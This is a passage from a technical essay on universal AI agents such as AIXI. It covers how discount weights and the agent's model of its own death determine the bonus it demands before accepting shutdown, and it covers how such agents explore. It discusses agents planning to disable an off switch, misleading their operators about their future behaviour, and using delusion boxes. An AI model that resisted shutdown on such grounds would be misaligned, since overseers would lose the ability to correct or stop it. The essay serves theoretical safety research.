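This condition first holds at step 127 and at every later step. From step 1, the agent therefore plans to tolerate the risk for 126 steps and then remove it, although it has only a 28% chance of surviving that long. Its operators could watch it leave the off switch alone for 126 steps and wrongly expect it to keep doing so.

### Looking past a dry spell

The value of survival also depends on the rewards an agent will receive, and a growing horizon makes that value less sensitive to temporary stretches without reward. Hutter studied a reward stream of one 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, whose average approaches one half. With quadratic weights, the value of the future also approaches one half, because the agent's horizon covers more and more runs as the agent ages. With geometric weights, the value keeps moving between almost 0 and almost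 1, because the runs eventually become longer than the horizon.

A run of 200 zeros begins at step 19,901 of this stream. At that step, a geometric agent with $\gamma=0.95$ would accept death for a bonus of 0.001, while the agent with quadratic weights would require a bonus of nearly 10,000.

Hutter proved that for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum, the long-run average reward and the limiting discounted value are equal if both exist. If the horizon grows in proportion to age, as it does with power weights, each exists whenever the other does, which was one of his reasons for recommending quadratic weights. With a faster-growing horizon, the discounted value can converge while the average keeps oscillating, and with a slower-growing one the reverse can happen.

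### How fast should the horizon grow?

Except for a small difference at early steps, quadratic weights belong to the family $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1$. For this family, the value of survival, measured in current reward, is about $t/(\beta-1)$. The effective horizon is far more sensitive to $\beta$. For $\beta=1.01$, a formula in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a horizon of about $10^{30}$ times the agent's age.

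With near-harmonic weights, $1/(t\ln^2 t)$, the effective horizon grows roughly as $t^2$, but the price grows only as $t\ln t$.

| Age in steps | Price, quadratic | Price, near-harmonic | Price, power with $\beta=1.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 23 | about 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | about 460 | about 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 6,900 | about 100,000 |

At these ages, the near-harmonic agent requires less compensation than the power agent, although the ratio of that compensation to its age keeps rising. It starts to require more than the power agent only at around step $10^{43}$.

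In 2003, Hutter preferred a more extreme choice, which he called the universal discount:

$$\gamma_k=2^{-K(k)}$$

Here $K$ is the program length that also sets AIXI's starting weights, applied to the step number $k$. For most steps the weight is at most $1/k$, and it never falls below a constant times $1/(k\log^2 k)$, so the curve resembles the near-harmonic one. But some enormous numbers, such as $10^{10^{100}}$, have very short programs, so the steps they number keep a large weight. This is why the effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

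Hutter found power weights appealing because they don't require the designer to choose a time scale, and he thought they might be enough for all practical purposes. As a theorist, though, he was uncomfortable with limiting the agent's foresight from the start to some multiple of its age, and any unusual multiple would need to be justified.

The universal discount gives the longest horizon for which the total reward is guaranteed to be finite and a program can approximate it from below. With this discount, a designer can also imitate any agent with a shorter horizon by making the rewards shrink over time.

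Under the universal discount, the weight of a reward in the test choice depends on how simple its step number is. Step 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$ and has a short program, while most of the steps near it do not. A reward at that step therefore has roughly a million times the weight of a reward at a typical neighbouring step, up to a constant factor that depends on the reference computer. The bonus needed to make the agent accept shutdown is smaller by the same factor. The agent still keeps to its plans, but it might refuse an enormous bonus at one step and accept a far smaller one at the next. Nobody can predict the required bonus in general, because no program computes $K$.

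By 2006, Hutter was advocating quadratic weights instead. His theorems about average reward require weights that never increase, so they don't cover the universal discount. Quadratic weights seem clearly better for an agent whose survival choices people need to predict, because the immediate reward the agent would give up to survive equals its age.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, calls quadratic discounting "more promising" than geometric discounting but uses no discount weights. Instead, it admits only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An agent that has already collected 0.9 has at most 0.1 left to gain, so it would accept shutdown in exchange for any larger bonus. The environment determines how the bonus needed changes with age. If the environment gives a reward of $1/(k(k+1))$ at each step $k$, the rewards after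 step $t$ add up to $t$ times the reward at step $t$, exactly as for the quadratic agent. Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant, but they point out that discount weights give whoever controls the agent an explicit way to adjust how short-sighted it is.

Growing horizons also affect learning. Hutter proved that with weights such as $1/k^2$, AIξ eventually does as well as AIμ in a class of environments where mistakes are reversible, while geometric weights fail the condition his proof needs. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that a weaker guarantee, which isn't restricted to such environments, requires the horizon to grow more slowly than age. Power weights like $1/k^2$ don't meet this requirement. They also don't qualify for the guarantees in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, which cover only weights whose effective horizon stays bounded.

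### A simulated AIμ on a chain

Lamont and colleagues compared geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in the AIXIjs simulator. Their agent approximated AIμ, so it already knew its environment. In each of 200 cycles, it could take a reward of 4 and return to the start of a chain, or move one step along the chain for no reward. The sixth step in a row gave a reward of 1,000. Always following the chain earned 33,000 in total, compared with 792 for always taking the small reward.

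The agent planned by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that samples possible futures and samples more often from actions that have scored well so far. An exploration setting controls how often the search tries other actions. For geometric and hyperbolic weights, the search looked 10 steps ahead and used 10,000 samples. For power weights, it looked 7 steps ahead and used 100,000 samples, with the exploration setting one tenth as large. Lamont and colleagues counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one step earlier.

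In tests with the geometric factor $\gamma$ ranging from 0.1 to 1.0, the agent took the small rewards for $\gamma$ up to 0.4 and followed the chain from 0.6 upward. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. It never acted inconsistently.

The experiments with hyperbolic weights $1/(1+\kappa\cdot\text{delay})$ used values of $\kappa$ from 1 to 3. At $\kappa=1.8$ the agent planned at every step to take one more small reward and then follow the chain, but it never started along the chain, and all 200 of its actions were inconsistent. At lower values it took the small rewards without planning to do anything else, and at higher values it followed the chain.

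With power weights and $\beta=1.01$, the agent took the small rewards for about 100 cycles. It then began to alternate between collecting the 1,000 and taking the small reward for a few cycles. The stretches of small rewards became shorter until the agent followed the chain without a break. It earned 15,412 in total and never acted inconsistently.

The last column of the following table gives the value of the 1,000 reward divided by the total value of six small rewards over the same six steps, calculated from the weights that Lamont and colleagues published.

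| Weights | Reported behaviour | Total reward | Advantage of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.4$ | small rewards | 792 | 1.5 times |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.5$ | erratic | not stated | 4 times |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.6$ | follows the chain | 33,000 | 8 times |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1$ | small rewards | 792 | 17 times |
| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=1.8$ | always postpones the chain | 792 | 13 times |
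| Hyperbolic, $\kappa=3$ | follows the chain | 33,000 | 10 times |
| Power, $\beta=1.01$ | small rewards, later the chain | 15,412 | 17 times at step 1, 41 times at step 100 |

An agent that planned exactly would follow the chain in every row. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the agent was erratic at $\gamma=0.5$ because the two policies had similar values, but under the weights they used, one policy was worth four times as much as the other. The search seems to have undervalued a reward that the agent could reach only by choosing the same action six consecutive times.

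The results for hyperbolic discounting have a more serious problem. A larger $\kappa$ reduces the weight of delayed rewards in the printed formula, so Lattimore and Hutter describe agents with a smaller $\kappa$ as more far-sighted. Lamont and colleagues report the opposite. An imprecise search could put the switch at the wrong value of $\kappa$, but it would not obviously reverse the direction of $\kappa$'s effect.

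Hyperbolic weights can still cause endless postponement. With the printed formula and an exact search 10 steps ahead, the agent follows the chain for $\kappa$ up to about 8. At higher values, it plans at every step to take one more small reward before following the chain, as the simulated agent did at $\kappa = 1.8$.

With power discounting, the agent becomes more far-sighted with age, as expected, but this only partly explains the experimental result. A reward five steps away has 16% of the weight of an immediate reward at step 1 and 95% at step 100. But the chain was already the better choice under the step 1 weights, so the discount alone can't explain why the agent acted short-sightedly for a hundred cycles. Lamont and colleagues acknowledge that their results depended on choosing suitable search settings, and *AIXIjs* had already plotted how AIμ's performance on such a chain varied with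 the exploration setting.

### Adding death to the chain

The agent cannot die in the simulation, since both actions keep it running and taking the small reward only sends it back to the start. The experiment therefore measures how long the agent will wait for a reward, not how much it will give up to survive.

Adding a third action that pays a bonus and then nothing forever would turn the chain into a version of the test choice. Following the chain earns about 167 per step on average. An agent with quadratic weights and exact planning should accept a bonus of 10,000 until about step 60 and refuse it afterwards.

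The search used for power weights could not have shown this, because it looked only 7 steps ahead. If an agent with quadratic weights counts only the present step and the next $H-1$ steps, its price of survival becomes

$$\frac{(H-1)\,t}{t+H}$$

With $H=7$, the agent would always give up fewer than 6 ordinary rewards to avoid shutdown, however old it is. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that cutting off consistent weights at a fixed depth does little harm if the depth is large enough, but no fixed depth stays large enough when the horizon keeps growing. As the agent ages, the weights inside its window become almost equal, and it turns into a fixed look-ahead agent, with the same reversals in its choices about shutdown. For the agent to give up nine tenths of what it would without the cutoff, its search would have to reach about nine times its age into the future.

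## How the agent's model represents its own end

A long horizon gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown only if the agent expects shutdown to reduce its future reward. If it is certain that taking the bonus in the test choice won't end its run, it will take even the smallest bonus, whatever its discount weights and even if it plans a million steps ahead. AIμ knows whether taking the bonus would end its run, but AIXI has to work this out, and some critics argue that it can't.

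### The objection that AIXI cannot conceive of dying

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the objection as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. AIXI models the world as a program that receives its actions and sends back percepts. Nothing else passes between the two, so AIXI cannot suppose that the world contains the hardware that does its thinking. One consequence, which Bensinger calls "immortalism", is that AIXI may correctly predict that an anvil will crush its computer and still expect to go on receiving percepts and choosing actions. If it has learned about its camera, it might even expect to see better once the lens is gone.

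Wyeth and Hutter (2025), who support the theory, accept in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI takes its policy as fixed, whatever happens in the environment. They compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

Bensinger's defender suggests that a finite horizon solves the problem, because an agent that doesn't care about reward after a certain step is as good as dead from then on. Bensinger answers that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, while a disaster can strike at any time. If an agent has a fixed lifetime of 1000 steps and can't represent an earlier end, then at step 500 it expects to collect the remaining 500 rewards whatever it does. It will therefore drop the anvil on itself for any bonus, however small.

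The defender also proposes that programmers train AIXI by lowering its rewards whenever it approaches a cliff, so that it keeps away without understanding why. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to avoid what the programmers punish, which may not be what is deadly, and might notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button. The punishment might also have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still hope to earn. An agent with steady rewards would lose that amount by dying, so a more far-sighted agent would need a larger punishment. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single punishment can't lower the agent's total reward by more than 1, so the programmers would have to cut off its reward for good to match the loss from death.

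Another proposal is to include programs that halt among AIXI's hypotheses. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that this wouldn't help much, because a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then halts needs extra code for halting, and nothing in AIXI's experience favours the longer program. Bensinger grants that after a sequence such as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI might well predict endless zeros. But an agent's experience before it falls off a cliff is far less orderly, and its bad stretches have always ended.

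If the program that predicts death is longer, AIXI considers death less probable but still possible, and a long horizon can offset the lower probability. Suppose two programs fit AIXI's history equally well, and the one in which the bonus is fatal is 10 bits longer. If these are the only candidates, AIXI gives the fatal one a probability of 1 in 1,025. With $\gamma=0.999$, it would accept any bonus worth more than about 0.97 ordinary rewards, but with $\gamma=0.99999$, the bonus would have to be worth more than about 98. Each further bit roughly halves this threshold, and doubling the horizon roughly restores it.

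### A world that can rewrite the agent

Designers can also write the danger into the agent's model. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) places the agent's program inside an environment that can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the program. At each step, the agent proposes the text of its next version, and the environment returns the text that will actually run. The agent is mortal in the sense that the new program may no longer pursue the old goal.

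Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. The agent looks a fixed number of steps ahead and weights them equally, though Ring and Orseau say their discussion also holds for more general horizons.

Ring and Orseau then give a reward-maximiser a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its percepts, including the reward, before they reach it. In the case they analyse, the environment can either leave the agent's program alone or replace it with a simpleton, which always acts in the same way and sets its own reward to 0. While the original program runs, the agent sets its reward to the maximum of 1. Its utility is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, the same as the survival agent's, and if it knows its environment, it behaves exactly like the survival agent. They argue for this without a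 rigorous proof, and they expect a learning agent to end up behaving in the same way.

A delusion box also removes most of the horizon's influence on the test choice. The agent already gets the maximum reward at every step, so no bonus can exceed one ordinary reward. Every geometric agent with $\gamma$ above one half then refuses every offer, so an agent with $\gamma=0.6$ makes the same choices as one with $\gamma=0.999$.

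Survival is less central to some other goals. An agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for a delusion box, because it learns nothing about the rest of the world from percepts it wrote itself. It needs an intact program to keep learning, but that alone doesn't satisfy it. Ring and Orseau conclude that the threat of death makes this agent somewhat more timid but doesn't turn it into a survival agent. An agent with a single goal to reach might first seek safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

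Later models place more of the agent inside its world. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent could give weight to a universe in which its later actions stop following its present policy, a possibility that AIXI leaves out. In an extreme model, also by Orseau and Ring, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

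### Missing probability as the chance of death

AIXI's standard definition already includes something that works like death. Its hypotheses are programs, and some programs go on computing forever without printing another percept. No algorithm can identify all of these and remove them, so AIXI's class has to include them. Such a hypothesis can have a semimeasure loss above 0:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t)=1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

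Martin and colleagues interpret the semimeasure's loss at step $t$ as the probability that the agent dies at that step. An agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and picks an action, so if no percept arrives, the agent can't act again. For any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

AIXI therefore does have hypotheses in which its experience ends, contrary to the claim of immortalism. Bensinger's argument about program length is still relevant to how probable they are, but a program doesn't always need extra code to stop producing percepts. Suppose a program simulates a room and reads AIXI's percepts from a camera in it. After an anvil crushes the camera, the program might search for the camera forever and print nothing. To keep producing percepts, it would need some rule for what AIXI sees without a camera. Either version could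 be shorter, depending on the details.

Theorem 5 of Martin and colleagues connects missing probability to the death state. Suppose that after some action, an environment gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.2, leaving a probability of 0.1 missing. The theorem uses a second environment with an added percept that has a reward of 0 and the missing probability of 0.1. Once this percept appears, it repeats at every later step. All other probabilities stay the same, and the total is 1. The new percept adds only zeros to the value formula, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

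An agent can therefore take its own death into account even if nothing in its model explicitly stands for death. Martin and colleagues note that, as a result, designers may find no representation of death they could recognise. Death's value of 0 results from the missing terms, so nobody has to choose it. Because of this value, AIμ switches from avoiding death to seeking it when all rewards are negative.

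### Whether rewards before death count

Theorem 5 assumes that the agent adds up its rewards in the recursive way. AIXI's original definition uses the iterative form instead. For a fixed lifetime $m$ with equal weights, and without the factor $1/\Gamma_t$, the two are

$$V_{\text{rec}}=\sum_{k=t}^{m}\sum_{e_{t:k}} r_k\,\nu(e_{t:k}\mid h_{<t}a_{t:k}),\qquad V_{\text{iter}}=\sum_{e_{t:m}}(r_t+\dots+r_m)\,\nu(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}a_{t:m})$$

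The recursive form counts each reward when it arrives, while the iterative form counts rewards only from histories that reach step $m$. The two forms agree if no probability is missing.

The two forms disagree in the test choice. With $m=1000$, an agent at step 990 has ten more ordinary rewards to lose. If it takes the bonus and the environment then stops sending percepts, the recursive form still counts the bonus, so the recursive agent accepts any bonus worth more than 10. The iterative form counts nothing because the history never reaches step 1000, so the iterative agent refuses every bonus up to step 999. At step 1000 the bonus arrives before the history is cut short, and the iterative agent accepts any bonus.

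If taking the bonus ends the run only with probability $q$, the break-even bonus at step 990 is $10q$ for the recursive agent and $10q/(1-q)$ for the iterative one.

| Chance that the bonus ends the run | Price, recursive | Price, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 990 |
| 100% | 10 | no bonus is enough |

The choice of formula hardly matters when the risks are small, so an experimenter who offered the two agents only slightly dangerous bonuses would not notice a difference between them.

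The iterative agent's refusal also depends on how its model describes death. If the environment sends a zero-reward percept forever instead of stopping its output, the history reaches step 1000, the bonus counts, and the agent again takes any bonus above 10. Theorem 5 therefore fails for iterative agents. AIXI's mixture contains both programs that stop and programs that send zero reward forever. If an iterative agent were certain that it would die after taking the bonus, but gave the two descriptions of death equal probability, it would take only a bonus above 20.

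A risk of ending that the agent can't influence doesn't affect the iterative agent's choices. If there is a 5% chance of ending after every step, the probability of every complete history from step $t$ to step $m$ is multiplied by the same factor, $0.95^{m-t}$, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Given a choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 fifty steps later, the recursive agent values the later reward at only 0.15 and takes the 1. The iterative agent waits for the 2, as if there were no risk. A constant risk of ending therefore acts like geometric discounting only for agents that use the recursive form.

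Leike and Hutter studied the iterative form with an infinite horizon, where $m$ grows without limit. In their Proposition 19, an agent chooses between two actions at the first step. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward $\varepsilon$, and then the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative agent chooses β for every $\varepsilon$ above 0, so with $\varepsilon=0.001$ it gives up 99.9% of the available reward.

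This result holds for any discount weights with a finite sum, provided that the first reward has nonzero weight. A short-sighted agent with $\gamma=0.01$ refuses to die, as does one with $\gamma=0.999$, so the refusal does not depend on how much the agent values future reward.

Strictly speaking, the formula multiplies the rewards by the probability that the agent survives forever, although Leike and Hutter speak of conditioning on that survival. Under a constant 5% risk of death at each step, this probability is 0, so every policy has a value of 0 and the agent has no preference among them.

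Leike and Hutter explained the original, iterative definition as a natural extension of minimax search, the method by which programs plan moves in two-player games. The definition causes trouble only because AIXI's hypotheses can end early. It is also harder to approximate than the recursive one. When rewards are non-negative, the recursive sum can only rise as $m$ grows, but the iterative sum can fall when histories turn out to end. They proved that, for some choices of reference computer, no program can approximate even a nearly optimal iterative AIXI with an infinite horizon. They said they would not debate whether it is reasonable to assume that an environment can end.

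### What AIXI learns by surviving

An agent that uses the recursive form still needs the right probability of death, but AIXI can learn only from histories in which it is alive. This causes no difficulty in a safe environment. If the true environment is computable and never ends, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death converges to 0 with probability 1 (Martin and colleagues, Theorem 9).

Theorem 10 concerns a risky environment $\mu$. It compares $\mu$ with a safe twin, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which scales up the probabilities of the possible percepts so that they add up to 1. The twin predicts the same percepts in the same proportions but leaves out death. Each time the agent survives a step, Bayes' rule changes the ratio of its beliefs in the two by the factor

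$$\frac{\mu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)}=1-L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)$$

This factor is never above 1, so the ratio never rises. The only observation that could favour $\mu$ is the agent's own death, and the agent can't learn from that.

Suppose an agent starts out assigning equal probability to two environments that are identical except that one has a 5% risk of death per step and the other has none. After surviving 100 steps, the agent gives the risky environment a probability of about 0.6% and estimates its chance of dying at the next step at 0.03%, although the chance is still 5% if the risky environment is the real one.

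Martin and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since the agent sees only the histories in which it survives. But the inference is correct given the agent's starting beliefs. If a large number of such agents were split evenly between the safe and risky environments, more than 99% of those still running after 100 steps would be in the safe one. The few survivors in the risky environment would be badly wrong about which environment they were in and would have no way to find out.

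As the agent grows more confident that there is no background risk, it requires a larger bonus to accept certain death. Suppose it discounts geometrically with $\gamma=0.99$, and both hypotheses agree that taking the bonus in the test choice is fatal. An agent that knew about the 5% risk would require a bonus of 15.8, and one that knew there was no risk would require 99. The learning agent starts halfway between them, at 57.4, and reaches 98.5 after 100 steps. It also becomes less willing to give up reward for protection against the background risk, even if the risk is real, because it no longer believes in it.

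Theorem 11 extends the result to the whole mixture. For any computable risky environment and any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimated chance of death converges to 0 with probability 1. The proof relies on the safe twin being one of AIXI's own hypotheses. The total expected squared difference between AIXI's predictions and the twin's is therefore at most $\ln 2\cdot K(\mu_{\text{norm}})$, so the differences converge to 0. Martin and colleagues note that this proof uses AIXI's simplicity prior and doesn't cover AIξ in general.

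An agent with a constant 5% risk of death is certain to die eventually and never experiences an infinite history, so the statement about the limit is vacuous for that environment. The bound is still informative because it also holds for histories drawn from the safe twin. With a constant risk, these histories look just like those of agents that have survived so far.

AIXI may nevertheless continue to believe that it could die. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay put, which is always safe, or jump off a cliff, which is always fatal. AIXI never jumps. While it stays put, the risky environment and its safe twin make identical predictions, so its relative belief in the two never changes. (The formula for the twin divides by zero after a jump, so the twin's predictions after a jump have to be chosen separately.) Martin and colleagues conclude that AIXI learns that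 it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. To become sure that it can survive a danger, it has to face that danger and survive.

The horizon determines what the agent does about a danger it has never tested. Suppose it believes there is a 1% chance that taking the bonus would be fatal, and nothing it observes changes this belief. The smallest bonus it would accept stays the same at every age with geometric weights, but with quadratic weights it equals 1% of the agent's age, measured in ordinary rewards. An agent with quadratic weights would therefore take a bonus worth 5 ordinary rewards at step 100 and refuse it at step 1,000, even though it has learned nothing new about the danger.

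Ring and Orseau reach a similar conclusion about their survival agent. In one environment, choosing action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this environment a high enough probability, it never chooses action 0 again, so it never learns whether the action has become harmless.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter argue that missing probability, called semimeasure loss, need not mean death. A program that stops making predictions may be a poor predictor, and they know of no strong argument that semimeasure loss tends to match the chance of death. They propose treating the loss as total ignorance about what happens next.

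On this reading, a hypothesis with missing probability stands for a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. For the earlier environment, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.2, the credal set contains every distribution that gives these outcomes at least those probabilities and divides the remaining 0.1 in any way among the possible percepts. The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions when it has many distributions instead of one.

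Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a non-negative quantity $f$ is

$$\oint f\,d\nu=\int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db$$

The formula adds up, over all levels $b$, the probability that the hypothesis guarantees for a result of at least $b$. Missing probability counts towards a level only if every possible continuation reaches it. For the hypotheses considered here, the sum equals the lowest expected value in the credal set, so the agent plans for the worst case. In the example, if a reward of 0 is possible, the worst distribution assigns the missing 0.1 to that reward, and the expected reward is 0.8. If the lowest possible reward is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.85.

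When $f$ is the total discounted reward, the Choquet integral equals the recursive value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative, and 0 is one of them. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, just like the death state. In the test choice with $\gamma=0.95$, an agent that treats the silence after the bonus as death and an agent that has no idea what will follow and assumes the worst both require a bonus of 19, so an observer couldn't distinguish them.

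The death and ignorance readings give different values when 0 isn't a possible reward. In the perilous environment, where the smallest reward is 1, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 on the death reading. On the ignorance reading it is worth 4/3, so it is better than always playing safe.

A shift in the reward scale also has different effects under the two readings. On the death reading, if every reward in the test choice is lowered by 1, the amount of reward the agent would give up to avoid shutdown falls from 19 to 0, as it did for the geometric agent. On the ignorance reading, the rewards in the worst continuation also fall by 1 per step, so the amount remains 19. Even if every reward were negative, the agent would have no reason to seek shutdown, because it would expect the worst possible rewards to follow. The tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggested relies on the death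 reading and wouldn't work on this agent.

Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI to goals other than reward, which makes the choice of reading more important. On the death reading, a designer can assign any utility to a history that ends, and could make ending after a finished task the best outcome. The Choquet integral can't express this preference, because it gives an ended history the utility of its worst possible continuation. But if a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. This isn't always true on the death reading, for example when rewards can be negative.

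Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. An optimist with the same credal set would assume that it receives the best possible rewards after its percepts stop, and would take any bonus.

They suggest looking for a principled way to normalise the probabilities instead. The usual method, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly ignores programs that make no prediction and rescales the rest. This would greatly weaken self-preservation. Suppose an agent gives 10% of its belief to programs that stop after it takes the bonus, and the other 90% to programs that continue with its usual income. With $\gamma=0.95$, the smallest bonus it would accept on the death reading is 1.9. After normalisation, it would accept any bonus.

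Normalisation helps with learning in a variant of AIXI that predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence. Wyeth and Hutter show that without normalisation, some sequences of actions prevent the variant's predictor from learning even an environment that simply returns each action as the reward. They don't know whether the agent would choose such actions. With normalisation, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions, but this guarantee covers only histories that never end.

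## Agents that explore for a full effective horizon

An agent that is still learning can sometimes find out whether an action is fatal only by taking it. In Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, the agent faces this problem at its first step. In one possible world, action α leads to hell and action β leads to heaven, while in the other world the outcomes are swapped.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, measures the damage by regret, which is how much less undiscounted reward an agent gets over its first $m$ steps than the best policy for its world would. Choosing α gives a regret of $m$ in the first world and 0 in the second, and choosing β gives the reverse. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of $m/2$ in both, and changing the discount weights doesn't help.

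If a third action keeps the agent where it is for a reward of 0.5, the agent can survive by always taking it, but then it never learns which action leads to heaven. An agent that thinks the two worlds are equally likely also expects an average reward of 0.5 from trying α, under any discount weights, because the consequences start at once and never change. The horizon matters when exploring lowers reward for a while before raising it.

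### Optimal in the long run

Since low regret is out of reach in general, Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, ask only that the agent eventually act well from wherever it has ended up. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\mu$,

$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0$$

Here $V^*_\mu$ is the best value that anyone could get from the present history by knowing $\mu$. The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of this gap goes to zero:

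$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr]\to 0$$

The weak form lets an agent make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time.

Under both definitions, an agent can count as optimal even after it dies. Once it is in a trap that gives a reward of 0 forever, the best possible value is also 0, so the gap is 0. In the original heaven-and-hell example, every policy is asymptotically optimal from the second step. Lattimore and Hutter thought this problem was unavoidable for learners in worlds where mistakes can be permanent. Leike points out in his thesis that an asymptotically optimal agent also has to explore the traps, because one of them might hide a large reward.

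### Why short trials are not enough

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount weights are computable. Their proof starts with an environment in which "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. If the agent chooses "down" for long enough to use up a quarter of its remaining discount weight, its value at the start of that stretch is at most 0.375 instead of 0.5. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore eventually stop making such long trials.

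But another computable environment looks the same until the agent has stopped. After that point, an unbroken stretch of "down" of the same length makes every later "down" give a reward of 1. Always going down is now worth at least 0.75, but the agent never completes the stretch, so it gets at most 0.5. The required stretch is 6 steps for $\gamma=0.95$, 29 for $\gamma=0.99$ and 288 for $\gamma=0.999$.

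An agent with geometric discounting can attain the weak form. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that keeps a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $n$ it also has a $1/n$ chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts $\log n$ steps. Because a geometric agent's horizon is constant, the bursts eventually become longer than the horizon, yet the agent explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps.

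This guarantee concerns the very distant future. With $\gamma=0.95$, a burst must last 45 steps to cover nine tenths of the agent's discount weight. With natural logarithms, bursts reach that length only around step $3.5\times10^{19}$.

With the quadratic weights $1/(k(k+1))$, even the weak form fails. The steps from $t$ to $2t$ carry about half of the weight remaining at step $t$, so a thorough trial takes as long as the agent has already run. Suppose "down" gives 0.25 during such a trial and "up" gives 0.5. By the end of each trial, the agent's average value over all steps so far is at least 1/64 below the best possible. If it keeps making these trials, the average gap does not converge to zero. If it stops, Lattimore and Hutter can construct a world in which one more trial would have led to a reward of 1, and the agent's value then stays at least 1/8 below the best possible forever.

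The weak form is impossible unless the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Leike's thesis gives this general condition, which Lattimore proved later. It rules out power and near-harmonic weights. Lattimore and Hutter note that if one drops the weights and admits only environments whose total reward is at most 1, their impossibility results still hold but their positive result is lost.

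All of these impossibility results apply only to deterministic policies, as the thesis emphasises. An agent that chooses at random when to explore can do better.

### AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. In his argument, as Leike's thesis presents it, exploring means walking down an unrewarded corridor about as long as the agent's effective horizon. AIXI eventually decides that its present strategy is good enough and stops exploring the corridor. If the environment later puts a large reward at the far end, AIXI doesn't find out, and its value stays 0.5 below the best possible.

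*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simpler case. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability one-half to the risky action always giving 0, and spreads the other half over the possible starting steps, with early ones more likely. With $\gamma=0.9$, testing the risky action at the beginning is worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. But if a test at step 100 fails, any later test is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent should take the safe action forever.

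The same calculation with other discount factors shows that more patient agents explore for longer. An agent stops testing for good if a test fails at about step $1/(1-\gamma)-2$ or later, which is step 8 for $\gamma=0.9$, step 98 for $\gamma=0.99$ and step 998 for $\gamma=0.999$. With quadratic weights, the agent never stops for good. After a failure at step $s$, a single test at any step after $2s+3$ is better than never testing again, because one lost reward matters less and less to an agent whose horizon keeps growing. Orseau's argument still applies to AIXI, because the corridor in that argument grows with the horizon.

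AIXI's starting beliefs can also prevent exploration. The thesis constructs a "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from a chosen policy very probably leads to hell. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the policy's expected value stays above a small threshold. If the horizon is bounded, such a prior can trap a Bayesian agent even in environments where it could recover from every mistake. A growing horizon prevents this, because exploring those environments then takes up a negligible part of the future.

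### Committing to a plan

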